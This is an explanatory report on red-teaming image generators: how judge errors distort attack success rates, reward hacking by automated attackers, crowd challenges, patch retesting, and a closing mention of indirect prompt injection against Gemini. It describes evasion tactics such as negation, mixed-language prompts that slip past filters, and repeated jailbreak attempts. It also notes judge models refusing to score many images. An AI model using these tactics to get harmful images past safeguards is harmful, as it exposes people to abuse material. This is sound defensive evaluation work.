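Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed violations. Most judges give each picture a score, and the tester chooses the score above which a picture counts as a violation. Raising this threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Kharlapenko and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model (one that takes pictures as well as text), as the judge. On 582 labelled pictures, a threshold of 0.7 gave a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.84. At 0.8, precision rose to 0.95 and recall fell to 0.39. For the DALL·E 3 pictures alone,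 recall fell from 0.77 to 0.09. Tests that keep the judge fixed therefore need to keep its threshold fixed too.

Precision also depends on how common violations are in the set. On another group of labelled pictures, Gemini's precision for nudity was 0.87 for the generator Leonardo.ai, 0.67 for DALL·E 3 and 0.51 for Nano Banana Pro, one of Google's generators. The published counts imply that Gemini wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless pictures from each generator, but the share of real violations was 53%, 28% and 16% respectively. When violations are rarer, false alarms make up more of what the judge flags, even if it wrongly flags the same share of harmless pictures.

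All of this assumes that the human labels are right. Members of the research team labelled about 1,300 pictures as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only the last label counted. They had minimal guidance, with no detailed rubric or examples. In most of the sets, three or four people labelled each picture, and Fleiss' kappa measures how far they agreed:

κ = (A − A_chance) / (1 − A_chance).

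A is the average share of annotator pairs who gave a picture the same label. A_chance is the share that would match if everyone labelled at random in the overall proportions, which is the sum of the squared proportions. κ is 1 when annotators agree fully and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. For example, if 60% of all labels are "no or weak", 20% "borderline" and 20% "explicit", A_chance is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. If A is 0.70, κ is (0.70 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), or about 0.46.

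For nudity, κ was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the generator. For other categories of DALL·E 3 pictures, it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. A κ of 0.24 means that pairs of annotators agree on only 57% of pictures, given the label proportions in the example. Another three annotators could easily have reached different verdicts on many of the hate pictures, so some of Gemini's apparent mistakes there may be disagreements among people. But κ covers all three labels, and disagreements between "no or weak" and "borderline" lower it without affecting the success rate. Agreement on what counts as explicit may therefore be better than these figures suggest.

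### The same pictures, scored by five judges

The team wrote criteria for each category based on the target policies and revised them during small pilot runs, after looking at false alarms. They froze the criteria before the main comparisons, apart from minor adjustments for harder targets. They compared Gemini, which applied these criteria, with four judges common in earlier work: NudeNet, an open-source nudity detector; CLIP-NSFW and Q16, classifiers built on the image encoder CLIP; and InternVL2, an open vision-language model.

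The share of pictures that a judge flags equals the true share × recall / precision. Applying this to the published figures for nudity gives the approximate rate that each judge would have reported:

| Source of the pictures | People | Gemini | NudeNet | CLIP-NSFW | Q16 | InternVL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 53% | 46% | 33% | 72% | 80% | 63% |
| DALL·E 3 | 28% | 29% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 63% |
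| Nano Banana Pro | 16% | 23% | 3% | 18% | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 33% | 34% | 11% | 30% | 8% | 94% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 25% | 41% | 7% | 70% | 10% | 83% |

These percentages cover only pictures that the team selected for labelling, so they don't measure how safe the generators are. The results also depend heavily on the judge. A tester using InternVL2 would have reported 94% of the GPT-Image-2 pictures as violations, while one using Q16 would have reported 8%. Q16 greatly overcounted violations on three generators and greatly undercounted them on the other two, so no single factor could correct its results.

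NudeNet's errors would make a defended generator look much safer than it is. By its count, the share of violations was about ten times as high in the Leonardo.ai set as in the DALL·E 3 set, compared with about twice as high by the human count. NudeNet found 55% of the violations from Leonardo.ai, where they were common, and 8% of those from DALL·E 3. (Kharlapenko and colleagues put its recall on well-defended generators at 4–8%, although their table ranges from 5% to 24%.) Studies of concept erasure could have the same problem, since many of them score nudity with automatic detectors. If the violations that survive erasure are subtler, the detector will miss more of them and the study will overstate the benefit.

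Chouldechova and colleagues give a general formula for this kind of error. If α is the true success rate, a judge will on average report

recall × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α),

where the false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if it catches 76% of violations and wrongly flags 16% of harmless outputs on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second. Sharing a judge isn't enough, then, and neither is equal overall accuracy. They cite a real case from language models, in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

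A judge can also get the right total by accident. On the DALL·E 3 pictures, Gemini's violation rate of 29% almost exactly matched the human figure because its errors happened to nearly cancel out. It missed about 16 of the 53 violations and wrongly flagged about 18 harmless pictures. Its errors didn't cancel out on the Nano Banana 2 pictures.

The comparison favours Gemini in some ways. The team chose Gemini's threshold using human labels but kept the older judges at the thresholds from earlier papers. They also chose pictures for the main nudity set partly by Gemini's score, taking extra from the high end. This probably inflates Gemini's recall, because violations with low scores were less likely to be included. The older judges' failures are too large for these choices to explain them all, but the older judges did do well in some cases. On Leonardo.ai, CLIP-NSFW did about as well as Gemini.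 On self-injury pictures from Nano Banana 2, InternVL2 found 98% of violations at a precision of 0.66, while Gemini found 58% at 0.93.

A newer or larger model isn't automatically a better judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned errors on 261 of the 582 pictures, and GPT-4.1 refused 242. Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 30% of the violations at the same threshold. If a tester counts refused pictures as harmless, a judge that refuses often will make a generator look safe.

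### What happened when the team rescored old attacks

Many automated attacks use a judge during training as well as at the end. The attacking model writes a prompt, the judge scores the picture, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. If the judge wrongly flags some kind of harmless picture, the attacking model learns to produce such pictures, which researchers call reward hacking. These pictures are the easiest way to get a high score because the generator's filters should let them through.

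Kharlapenko and colleagues ran three attacks of this kind and then scored the same pictures with Gemini. Curiosity-driven red-teaming succeeded 100% of the time according to the classifier it trained on and 0% according to Gemini. For their version of FGPI, the share of successful prompts fell from 73.3% to 6.7% with Gemini's scoring. On DALL·E 3, RPG-RT succeeded on 17 of 33 prompts (52%) according to NudeNet, but Gemini flagged only three of its 990 attempts (0.3%). The drop from 52% to 0.3% looks larger than it is because the first figure counts prompts and the second counts attempts. The three flagged pictures could come from three different prompts, which would be 9% of the 33.

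The pictures stayed the same, so a change in the generator can't explain these drops. The team then retrained the attacks using Gemini's scores, and the share of pictures that Gemini flagged rose from 0% to 13.0% for Curiosity, from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT. So the old judges had also made the attacks less effective, because attacks trained on their scores were rewarded for harmless pictures and not for many real violations. A developer who relied on the old judges would have seen many false alarms while missing failures that needed fixing.

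Gemini provided both the new training signal and the final score, so some of the improvement may come from attackers learning Gemini's mistakes. The team partly addressed this by comparing Gemini with six other models, which agreed with it on 75% to 84% of the 582 pictures. Different models can make the same mistakes, so human review is a better check.

Kharlapenko and colleagues got different results with the older attacks SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt. On the downloadable models from the original experiments, these attacks succeeded 92% to 100% of the time, close to the published figures. On DALL·E 3, all three scored 0% with both human reviewers and the attacks' own judges, so a lenient judge can't account for the drop. The attacks may have failed because DALL·E 3's filters are stronger or because OpenAI has patched the weaknesses they used. The team attributes the high published rates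 on well-defended generators mainly to judge errors, reward hacking and reliance on particular starting prompts. Their evidence supports this for the attacks they rescored, but it can't show what DALL·E 3 would have produced when the earlier researchers tested it.

The team acknowledges that its reproductions are also imperfect. The FGPI paper reported 85.71% on DALL·E 3 but came without usable code, so the team rebuilt the method from its description. The RPG-RT paper reported 31.33% using ten prompts that aren't public, and the team substituted 33 others.

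Success rates also depend on the filter's settings. One experiment used the same generator (a version of FLUX.2) throughout and changed only the cut-off at which OpenAI's moderation tool blocked a picture for sexual content. With a permissive cut-off of 0.85, Gemini flagged 13.0% of the pictures from the retrained Curiosity attack and 8.3% of those from FGPI. At a strict cut-off of 0.05, both rates were zero, though FGPI's zero comes from about 375 pictures and is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. Training under the strict cut-off didn't help, because it produced almost no successes to learn from. FGPI's data collection yielded three apparent successes in 1,550 attempts with the strict filter, compared with 51 in 1,444 with the permissive one. Two papers could therefore correctly report 13% and 0% for the same attack, generator and judge if their filters used different cut-offs.

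### Human-verified results on current generators

The study's own attack uses a language model to develop general strategies for writing prompts and keeps the ones that work best. It makes three pictures for each prompt. These are the per-prompt rates for nudity from its final stage:

| Generator | Prompts flagged by Gemini | Prompts confirmed by people | 95% interval, assuming 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
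| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% | 10.6–16.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% | 7.2–12.4% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.06% | 3.27% | 2.0–5.2% |

Human reviewers rejected between a third and nearly half of the prompts that Gemini had flagged. Without that review, the study would have overstated its success by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

Kharlapenko and colleagues don't give confidence intervals for these results. The intervals in the table are, if anything, too narrow, because the budget of 1,500 pictures per generator covered at most 500 prompts. Many of those prompts came from the same few strategies, which further reduces the independent evidence. The ranking of the first two generators is also uncertain, because the confirmed rate in the earlier stage of the search was slightly higher for Nano Banana 2 (5.72%) than for DALL·E 3 (5.16%).

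The confirmed rates probably still undercount the violations the attack produced. Reviewers apparently checked only pictures that Gemini had flagged, so they would not have seen any violations it missed. Gemini's recall on the labelled sets was 0.91 for Nano Banana 2 but about 0.70 for DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2, so the undercount is probably greater for those two. Counting borderline pictures as violations, as a strict policy might, would raise all three rates.

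In *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, an October report on the study for the Swiss news site watson, Kern (2026) wrote that newer models are said to be even more prone to producing forbidden nude pictures. The table suggests the opposite, since GPT-Image-2 did much better than the older DALL·E 3. But the table covers only one attack and doesn't include GPT-Image-2.5.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

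For hate, violence, self-injury and suicide, Gemini flagged too many pictures for people to check them all. In most of these cases the team labelled a sample and multiplied the judged rate by the precision. For hate on DALL·E 3, Gemini flagged 69.9% of prompts and its precision was 0.47, so the precision-adjusted rate is

69.9% × 0.47 = 32.9%.

Correcting for precision can change which problem looks most urgent. On Nano Banana 2, Gemini flagged graphic violence slightly more often than self-injury (54.9% of prompts versus 50.5%). Its precision was 0.38 for violence and 0.93 for self-injury, so the adjusted rates are 20.9% for violence and 47.0% for self-injury.

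Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms but doesn't add the missed violations. To include them, the tester also has to divide by recall:

true rate ≈ judged rate × precision / recall.

Gemini's recall for hate on DALL·E 3 was 0.84, which would raise the estimate from 32.9% to about 39%. For suicide, the judged rate was 21.4%, with precision of 0.47 and recall of only 0.37. Adjusting for precision lowers the rate to 10.1%, but adjusting for recall as well raises it to 27%, above the judged rate. The 27% is very rough because the sample contained only 19 violations, of which Gemini detected seven, but it shows that a rate adjusted only for precision can be far too low.

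The hate figure has two other problems. The precision of 0.47 comes from about 45 flagged pictures, so the true precision could plausibly be from 0.33 to 0.61, and the adjusted rate from 23% to 43%. The correction also applies a precision measured per picture to a rate measured per prompt, and each prompt has three pictures. If Gemini flags two pictures from one prompt, at least one real violation is more likely than if it flags only one. If the three pictures were independent, the adjusted rate would be about 40% instead of 33%, before allowing for missed violations. Pictures from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so the adjusted rate is probably between those two figures.

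The evidence is weaker still for hate and suicide on the two newer generators. One person labelled 60 pictures per run, half with Gemini scores of 0.5 to 0.6 and half with scores of at least 0.7. These samples included no lower-scoring pictures, so the recall figures don't account for violations Gemini missed among them and are of little use. Outsiders also can't easily check these two categories, because the team is withholding the criteria to prevent misuse.

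### Comparing one year with another

In OpenAI's automated tests for sexual content, 2.07% of prompts got a forbidden picture past the defences of ChatGPT Images 2.0, compared with 1.04% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, one of the two models in the next release. This is a better comparison than most because both models faced the same prompts. But the percentages would fit a set of just 193 prompts, with four forbidden pictures from the older model and two from the newer one. If that was the size of the set, two missed violations in the newer model's results would be enough to erase the improvement. OpenAI reports that the difference isn't statistically significant and warns that its automated labels may contain errors.

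OpenAI's 2.07% can't be compared directly with the 3.27% that Kharlapenko and colleagues at White Circle found for GPT-Image-2, presumably the generator behind Images 2.0, because the two were measured differently. OpenAI used a fixed list of prompts and automated labels covering all sexual content. White Circle searched for prompts that worked, generated three images from each, and had people confirm cases of female nudity.

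Testers who want to compare results across years should keep the pictures, where that is legal, along with the prompts, scores and refusals, so that they can score old and new pictures with one judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that reanalysing logged data was often impossible because researchers hadn't recorded enough detail. They also recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack. The judge itself may be harder to keep, because a company can change or withdraw a hosted model such as Gemini. Testers would then have to run the replacement on the old labelled pictures before using it on new ones.

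People also need to label a random sample of the pictures that the judge did not flag in each new run. If they find no violations in a sample of 300, the share of violations among the unflagged pictures is probably below 1%.

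## Finding failures with crowds, experts and automated testers

An attack library built from published papers contains only documented attacks. To find other failures, researchers and developers recruit people to look for them, or build programs that search automatically. The people may be volunteers, paid students or a developer's own staff. Testers mostly find the kinds of failure they know how to recognise, so the choice of testers affects which failures are found.

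### A public challenge

Adversarial Nibbler is a public red-teaming challenge that Google researchers run with several universities and companies. Participants submit prompts that look harmless but produce harmful pictures. A prompt filter is likely to let such prompts through, and people who mean no harm may type them.

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, from July to October 2023. Participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, unlabelled and in random order. If a picture was harmful, they selected it and answered four questions: what trick the prompt used, how a more accurate prompt would describe the picture, what kind of harm the picture showed and which group of people it targeted, if any. Five professional raters then judged each submission. Participants earned 0.2 points for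 each rater who judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, multiplied by a score for variety, and a public leaderboard showed the totals.

The round attracted 214 people, of whom 88 submitted something. It produced over 10,000 prompt-image pairs with automatic safety labels, including about 1,500 with detailed human labels. One participant tried 7,161 prompts, about three-fifths of the total, and supplied 37% of the submissions. An open challenge can therefore depend heavily on one person, although Quaye and colleagues used only a sample of that participant's entries in their analysis.

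Participants used some tricks that the organisers hadn't listed. Some relied on negation, which image generators often fail to apply, so naming something to exclude it can make it appear in the image. Others exploited the models' poor handling of religious taboos and of cultures outside North America and Europe.

The raters judged that fewer than a third of the submissions paired a safe prompt with an unsafe picture, as the challenge asked. The count is about 470 of 1,520, calculated by combining the published figures. A prompt or picture counts as unsafe here unless at least three of the five raters called it safe. In many of the other submissions, both the prompt and the picture were unsafe. Quaye and colleagues think the raters recognised the intent behind prompts that text classifiers passed.

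The submissions also served as a test of automatic image classifiers. People judged 70.5% of the submitted pictures unsafe, and the classifiers missed 14% of those, or 9.9% of all submissions. The test combined seven classifiers, any one of which could flag a picture, so a service that relied on a single classifier would probably miss more. However, the generators already had some safety filtering, which may have kept obvious violations from reaching the participants, so the miss rate for harmful pictures in general could be lower.

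Participants and raters disagreed most about stereotypes:

| Harm in the picture | Participants | At least one rater | At least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Hate or harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they regard as a stereotype, and acknowledge that the raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. A majority vote works reasonably well for nudity, but for stereotypes it would have thrown out almost everything the crowd reported, including any real failures that the raters lacked the background to recognise.

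Nibbler gives developers a set of difficult prompts that they can run on their own systems, but it doesn't give an attack success rate for any particular generator. The organisers chose not to publish results by model, partly to avoid advertising weaknesses and partly because providers could change their models and filters during the round.

### Later rounds and local testers

Website traffic suggested that about 70% of the first round's participants came from North America and Europe, and almost none from Africa. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, describe a second round in Sub-Saharan Africa, which ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Google presented the challenge at developer conferences in Ghana and Nigeria and held an event in Lagos. Of the 111 participants, 83 came from the region, and the round added about 3,000 examples. Some participants objected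 to a picture of a cat's eye because cats are locally associated with witchcraft, and a rater without that background would have had no reason to flag it.

The third round of Adversarial Nibbler was open in May 2024, when Google was also planning to involve communities in South Asia. A large data collection through universities followed. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) presents 26,139 failures found by at least 524 students in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. The paper treats PLACES as a separate dataset and compares it with Nibbler's, though the students used an interface modelled on Nibbler's. SJEC, the engineering college that took part in Karnataka, calls its student campaign the Adversarial Nibbler Challenge and reports that over 300 students registered and 150 were selected (SJEC, *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* page). The project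 therefore seems to have continued in a different form, and it is unclear whether the open challenge still accepts entries.

PLACES gave its testers much more support than an open website can. Each university could recruit up to 200 students and 15 staff to supervise them over 12 weeks, with average pay of $120 to $150. The students attended workshops on AI safety and discussed local symbols and customs that a generator might get wrong. Supervisors checked the submissions, and the research team sent back examples of original and repetitive prompts.

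The students reported failures that didn't fit the harm categories on the form. Some pictures broke religious rules or local laws. Others left out the people they were supposed to show. A request for a surgeon from Ghana's Ewe people, for example, produced a white man operating on a sheep. Developers may well want to fix such errors, but many content policies wouldn't forbid the pictures. The total of 26,139 is therefore a poor measure of how often the generators break their developers' rules. It also excludes the prompts that caused no problem.

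Local recruitment didn't increase the share of prompts with a culturally specific reference, which was 58% in PLACES and 74% in the Nibbler data. It did change the subjects of those references, as the students wrote more about food, places, rituals and social life, while Nibbler's references were more often about art.

Many of the students' prompts mixed English with a local language. To test whether this gets past prompt filters, Rastogi and colleagues ran two classifiers on the original prompts and on English translations. One of them, ShieldGemma, passed 39% of the mixed prompts whose English versions it flagged. It also flagged some mixed prompts whose English versions it passed, so its overall rates were similar, at 5.5% for the English versions and 4.9% for the originals. The other classifier, Perspective API, flagged 20.9% and 20.6%. Mixing languages mostly changed which prompts the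 classifiers caught and had little effect on how many, but an attacker who can try several wordings would still benefit.

### Expanding what people find

Human testing is slow. In Nibbler's first round, five raters each spent about five minutes on every submission, or roughly 630 hours in total for 1,518 prompt-image pairs.

In Seed2Harvest, the method behind *From Seed to Harvest*, researchers first analysed 3,748 human-written prompts to identify the strategies their writers used. Language models then applied those strategies to human "seed" prompts to produce new variations. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging the Scale Gap* that the expanded sets covered, on average, about 20 times as many places and demographic groups as the human prompts and were about as effective.

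This is a good way to check whether a failure that affects one nationality also affects others. It is less likely to find a new kind of failure, because the strategies come from prompts that people have already written. Adding a country's name to a prompt doesn't supply the local knowledge needed to recognise the cat's eye as a problem.

### Automated testers

An automated tester writes the prompts as well as varying them. *ART* (2024) describes a system that divides the work among three kinds of model:

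1. The Writer, a language model, rewrites a harmless starting prompt to suit a chosen category of harm, such as violence.
2. The target generator makes a picture from the new prompt.
3. The Guide, a vision-language model, examines the prompt and picture and suggests a change.
4. The Writer revises the prompt, and the cycle continues for 50 rounds.
5. The Judges, a group of text and image detectors, score the prompts and pictures at the end.

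ART has the same aim as Nibbler, so a prompt counts only if all four text detectors classify it as safe. ART then generates five images from the prompt, which succeeds if any of six image detectors flags at least one of them. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 56% of ART's prompts succeeded, averaged over seven categories of harm. The rates for two later versions were 58% and 63%. A round takes about 20 seconds, and a full run takes about 17 minutes.

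These rates probably overestimate how many prompts led to harmful pictures. Six detectors and five pictures give each prompt 30 chances to trigger a false alarm, and even ordinary photo captions counted as successes 6% of the time. For violence, the Q16 classifier flagged 400 pictures, while Stable Diffusion's own safety filter flagged 24. Part of that gap is expected, because the filter was designed mainly for sexual content. But Kharlapenko and colleagues found that Q16 can greatly overcount violations, at least for nudity. Three of the six image detectors also helped select ART's training examples, so the Writer may have learned to produce whatever those detectors flag.

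The generators in the main experiments also ran without safety filters, so the rates don't apply to a commercial service. *ART* does include case studies in which its prompts got harmful pictures past the filters of DALL·E 3 and Midjourney.

ART also relied on people's ideas, because its training data included 15,607 prompts from Lexica, a public gallery of generated images. Text detectors had passed these prompts, but image detectors had flagged the resulting pictures. The prompts give ART a wide range of material for its seven categories, but it has no obvious way to find pictures that are offensive for reasons its detectors don't cover, as the students in Ghana and India did.

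FLIRT, an automated tester by Mehrabi and colleagues, relies more directly on feedback. A language model writes prompts by imitating examples, and the system updates the prompts according to the pictures they produce, so FLIRT can adapt to a particular generator during the test without retraining the language model. Its weakness, according to *ART*, is that the feedback is based only on the pictures, so nothing discourages openly violent or sexual prompts. When the ART team tried FLIRT, all the prompts it generated were harmful. A prompt filter should catch many of these, so FLIRT is more useful for testing a generator alone than for testing a service with filters.

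Testers that learn from a judge's feedback, such as FLIRT, also risk reward hacking if the judge is faulty. ART is less exposed to this during a run because its Judges score the pictures only after the last round.

### Developers' own tests

Developers can have people test a model before release, while there is still time to change it, and can keep the successful prompts private. OpenAI did this with DALL·E 2, but Quaye and colleagues point out that it acknowledged doing too little testing of harmless prompts that lead to harmful pictures. Nibbler's organisers set out to fill that gap.

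OpenAI's later system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, give failure rates. The rates for 4o image generation came from replayed conversations with human red-teamers, and the rates for Images 2.5 came from prompts written by OpenAI's own staff.

OpenAI reports how often its defences failed in these tests, but outsiders can't rerun them. Nibbler, by contrast, publishes its prompts but doesn't report how each product performed.

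OpenAI also repeats some tests across releases, as it did with the sexual-content prompts for Images 2.0 and 2.5, but this checks for regressions rather than searching for new failures.

The first Nibbler round used no Google generators, but PLACES included Google's Imagen and Muse. The headline total combines failures from all the generators, so it isn't a safety rate for either Google model.

### The people who look at the pictures

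Red-teaming exposes people to disturbing images, and productive testers see many of them. Each prompt in Nibbler's first round produced up to 12 images, so the most active participant could have seen almost 86,000 images in just over three months.

Nibbler's organisers advised participants to prepare for unsafe images, work in short sessions, take breaks and talk to other people. *DataPerf* (2022), the wider benchmark project that included Nibbler, also describes a Slack channel for contacting the organisers. Participants usually validate one another's submissions on the platform that hosted the challenge, but the organisers decided that requiring this would be unethical and hired professional raters with access to specialised support.

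PLACES offers some evidence of how much support testers need. All its students received practical tips and a list of mental health resources, and could leave without penalty. In Punjab, the budget also covered a counsellor, and roughly 39% of the students there used the service. This suggests that a list of resources isn't enough, although people see counsellors for many reasons and the figure doesn't show how many students were harmed. The other three groups may have had a similar need without the same help.

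Automation can reduce this exposure but can't remove it, because someone still has to check the automated judge's decisions, including those for the images it rates most harmful.

### Testing for images that are illegal to make

Testing whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime. Creating or possessing such images is illegal in the UK even if AI made them, as the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet explains. If the generator's defence fails during a test, the tester has created an illegal image. *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such images from the internet, describes this as a barrier to checking AI products.

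The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for this material. So they can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. They could then investigate whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or whether somebody has adapted it for that purpose. The original proposal covered only child sexual abuse material. Government amendments, described in Hanson (2025), *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, extended it to extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent.

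Section 111, in force since 29 June 2026, lets ministers create the defence through regulations, which Parliament has to approve. The Secretary of State then has to authorise the testers. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely candidates. Ministers can use the regulations to charge fees, attach conditions to an authorisation and make breaking those conditions an offence punishable by a fine. It is unclear whether ministers have made any regulations yet. Until they do, a tester who produces an illegal picture can't rely on this defence.

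Authorised testing will also need strict security, because every successful attack creates material that is illegal for anyone else to see. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports plans for a group that would work to prevent leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing.

The power in section 111 permits testing but doesn't require it. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC argued that testing should be mandatory. Another part of the Act gives some developers a reason to test. Since 29 June it has been an offence to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, but defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the subject's consent. A developer that had never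 tested its safeguards would presumably find that hard to prove.

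## Patching a deployed generator and testing it again

When testers find a failure in a deployed generator, the developer has to patch it quickly and then check whether the patch worked. In June 2026 Mindgard, a British AI security company, got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexualised images, and the BBC reported the findings. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) names the version as GPT-5.4. According to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), OpenAI said it had since added safeguards to block such requests, but the researchers said small changes to prompts could still lead to disturbing images.

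If both statements are accurate, OpenAI's safeguards stopped some wordings and missed others. The fix was therefore incomplete, but that doesn't show how much harder the attack had become. The researchers' statement would be true whether a changed prompt worked every time or once in a hundred attempts. Mindgard is an AI security company, so it also benefits from publicity about failures like these.

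### Reproducing the failure

The developer first has to reproduce the failure so that a fix can be tested against it. With a diffusion model, an operator who has logged the prompt, settings, model version and random starting noise can usually recreate the exact image. Running the same prompt with fresh noise then shows how often it produces a forbidden image. An outside tester usually has only the prompt and has to rerun it until the failure recurs.

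In July, Mindgard said the same jailbreak worked on SpaceXAI's Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Mindgard shared a video of it working over the weekend, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

That is plausible. If a prompt works 10% of the time, ten independent attempts all fail about 35% of the time, and a tester needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If it works 1% of the time, the tester needs 299. But SpaceXAI may also have changed a filter between the two tests, and it didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

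Suppose that, after a fix, a tester sends the reported prompt 50 times and gets no forbidden image. The prompt could still work up to about 6% of the time, and at that rate another 50 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one forbidden image. If the prompt worked only rarely before the fix, the tester may need hundreds of attempts to detect any improvement.

### Blocking a prompt and fixing a weakness

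The quickest patch is to make the prompt filter block the reported prompt. Retesting that prompt then confirms only that the filter blocks it. The patch doesn't fix the flaw that let the picture through, such as an image filter that misses certain injuries, so a different prompt can still produce a similar picture.

After a patch, testers therefore need to run more than the reported prompt:

1. The reported prompts, repeated often enough to detect a rare success.
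2. Close variants that the developer didn't use to build the patch.
3. The older attacks in the library.
4. Harmless requests, including some that resemble the attack.
5. A new attack designed around the patch.

Which variants to test depends on what the developer changed. For a new prompt filter, testers should vary the wording and language. For a new image filter, they should vary the pictures, since a filter adjusted on photographs might miss drawings. Axios noted that Grok's images looked more stylised than ChatGPT's, so a filter trained on one generator's failures might not work as well on the other's. Someone who didn't build the patch should write at least some of the variants, because the person who built it will tend to think of ones it already covers.

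Testers need to rerun older attacks because retraining a filter or moving its threshold affects every request, including those it used to handle correctly. Adding a defence can also make an attack more effective. When Lee and colleagues added their erasure method to another, the success rate of one attack rose slightly.

If a patched filter wrongly blocked another 0.1% of OpenAI's 4 billion images a week, it would stop about 4 million harmless images. An increase that small is hard to detect, because a test with 10,000 harmless requests has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points if the filter refuses 1% of them. Testers can learn more by running the same harmless prompts before and after the patch and reading the ones that the filter newly refuses. Few everyday prompts resemble forbidden content, so the set also needs harmless prompts that do, such as requests for medical illustrations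 of wounds after a patch aimed at gore.

### Updating a filter from a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed a way for developers of language models to patch a filter after seeing only a few examples of a new jailbreak. They didn't expect anyone to build a model that resists every attack, so they tried to block each family of attacks soon after it appeared. Their most successful version has four steps:

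1. Collect at least one successful example of the jailbreak.
2. Have a language model summarise the example's strategy and write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. Train the prompt filter on the example, the generated jailbreaks and some harmless requests.
4. Adjust the filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate for harmless requests where it was.

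The team tested this on three language models with six kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, one test used the same strategy on new harmful requests, and a second used a variant of the strategy that was new to the filter, such as a different code for disguising the request. With one example of each kind, the updated filter cut the jailbreaks' success rate by an average of 99.6% in the first test and 93.6% in the second.

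These are relative reductions. An attack that had worked on half of all requests would work on 0.2% after a 99.6% cut and on 3.2% after a 93.6% cut, which is 16 times as many. An attacker who can keep trying might still find a 3.2% success rate useful.

Peng and colleagues also tried having a language model write text patterns for the filter to match. After one example of each original jailbreak, this method also cut their success rate more than fifteenfold, but it did much worse than the trained filter on the unseen variants. Retesting with only the original jailbreaks would have made the two patches look more alike than they were.

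When the team trained the filter only on the observed jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both tests. When they trained the same filter on the full set of generated jailbreaks, the rate fell to about 1.3%. A developer who trains a filter only on the prompts in a bug report will therefore probably get a much weaker patch.

All the methods increased refusals of harmless requests, though the trained filter did so only slightly. The filter's harmless training examples and the harmless test requests both came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, so the filter might refuse other kinds of harmless request more often. WildChat's compilers had also screened out inappropriate content, so the test would have contained few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

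The unseen variants were also fixed in advance, so the test didn't include an adaptive attacker. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method might exploit its weaknesses. Adaptive attacks beat other filters in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so 93.6% probably overstates how well the method would work against a skilled attacker.

The method also requires the operator to recognise successful jailbreaks after they happen. An image service can't rely on its image filter for this, because the filter has already missed any forbidden picture that reached a user. The operator needs another source of examples, such as user reports, outside researchers or a slower, more accurate judge that reviews pictures later.

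Even a fast patch comes too late for the first victims. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single output can do serious harm. For image generators, such outputs would include a fake intimate picture of a real person.

### Google's repeated attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding routine at Google DeepMind, which continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The attacker hides instructions in something Gemini will read for the user, such as an email or a calendar entry, to try to make Gemini send the user's private data to the attacker. These tests don't involve generating pictures, but the same routine could be used on an image generator.

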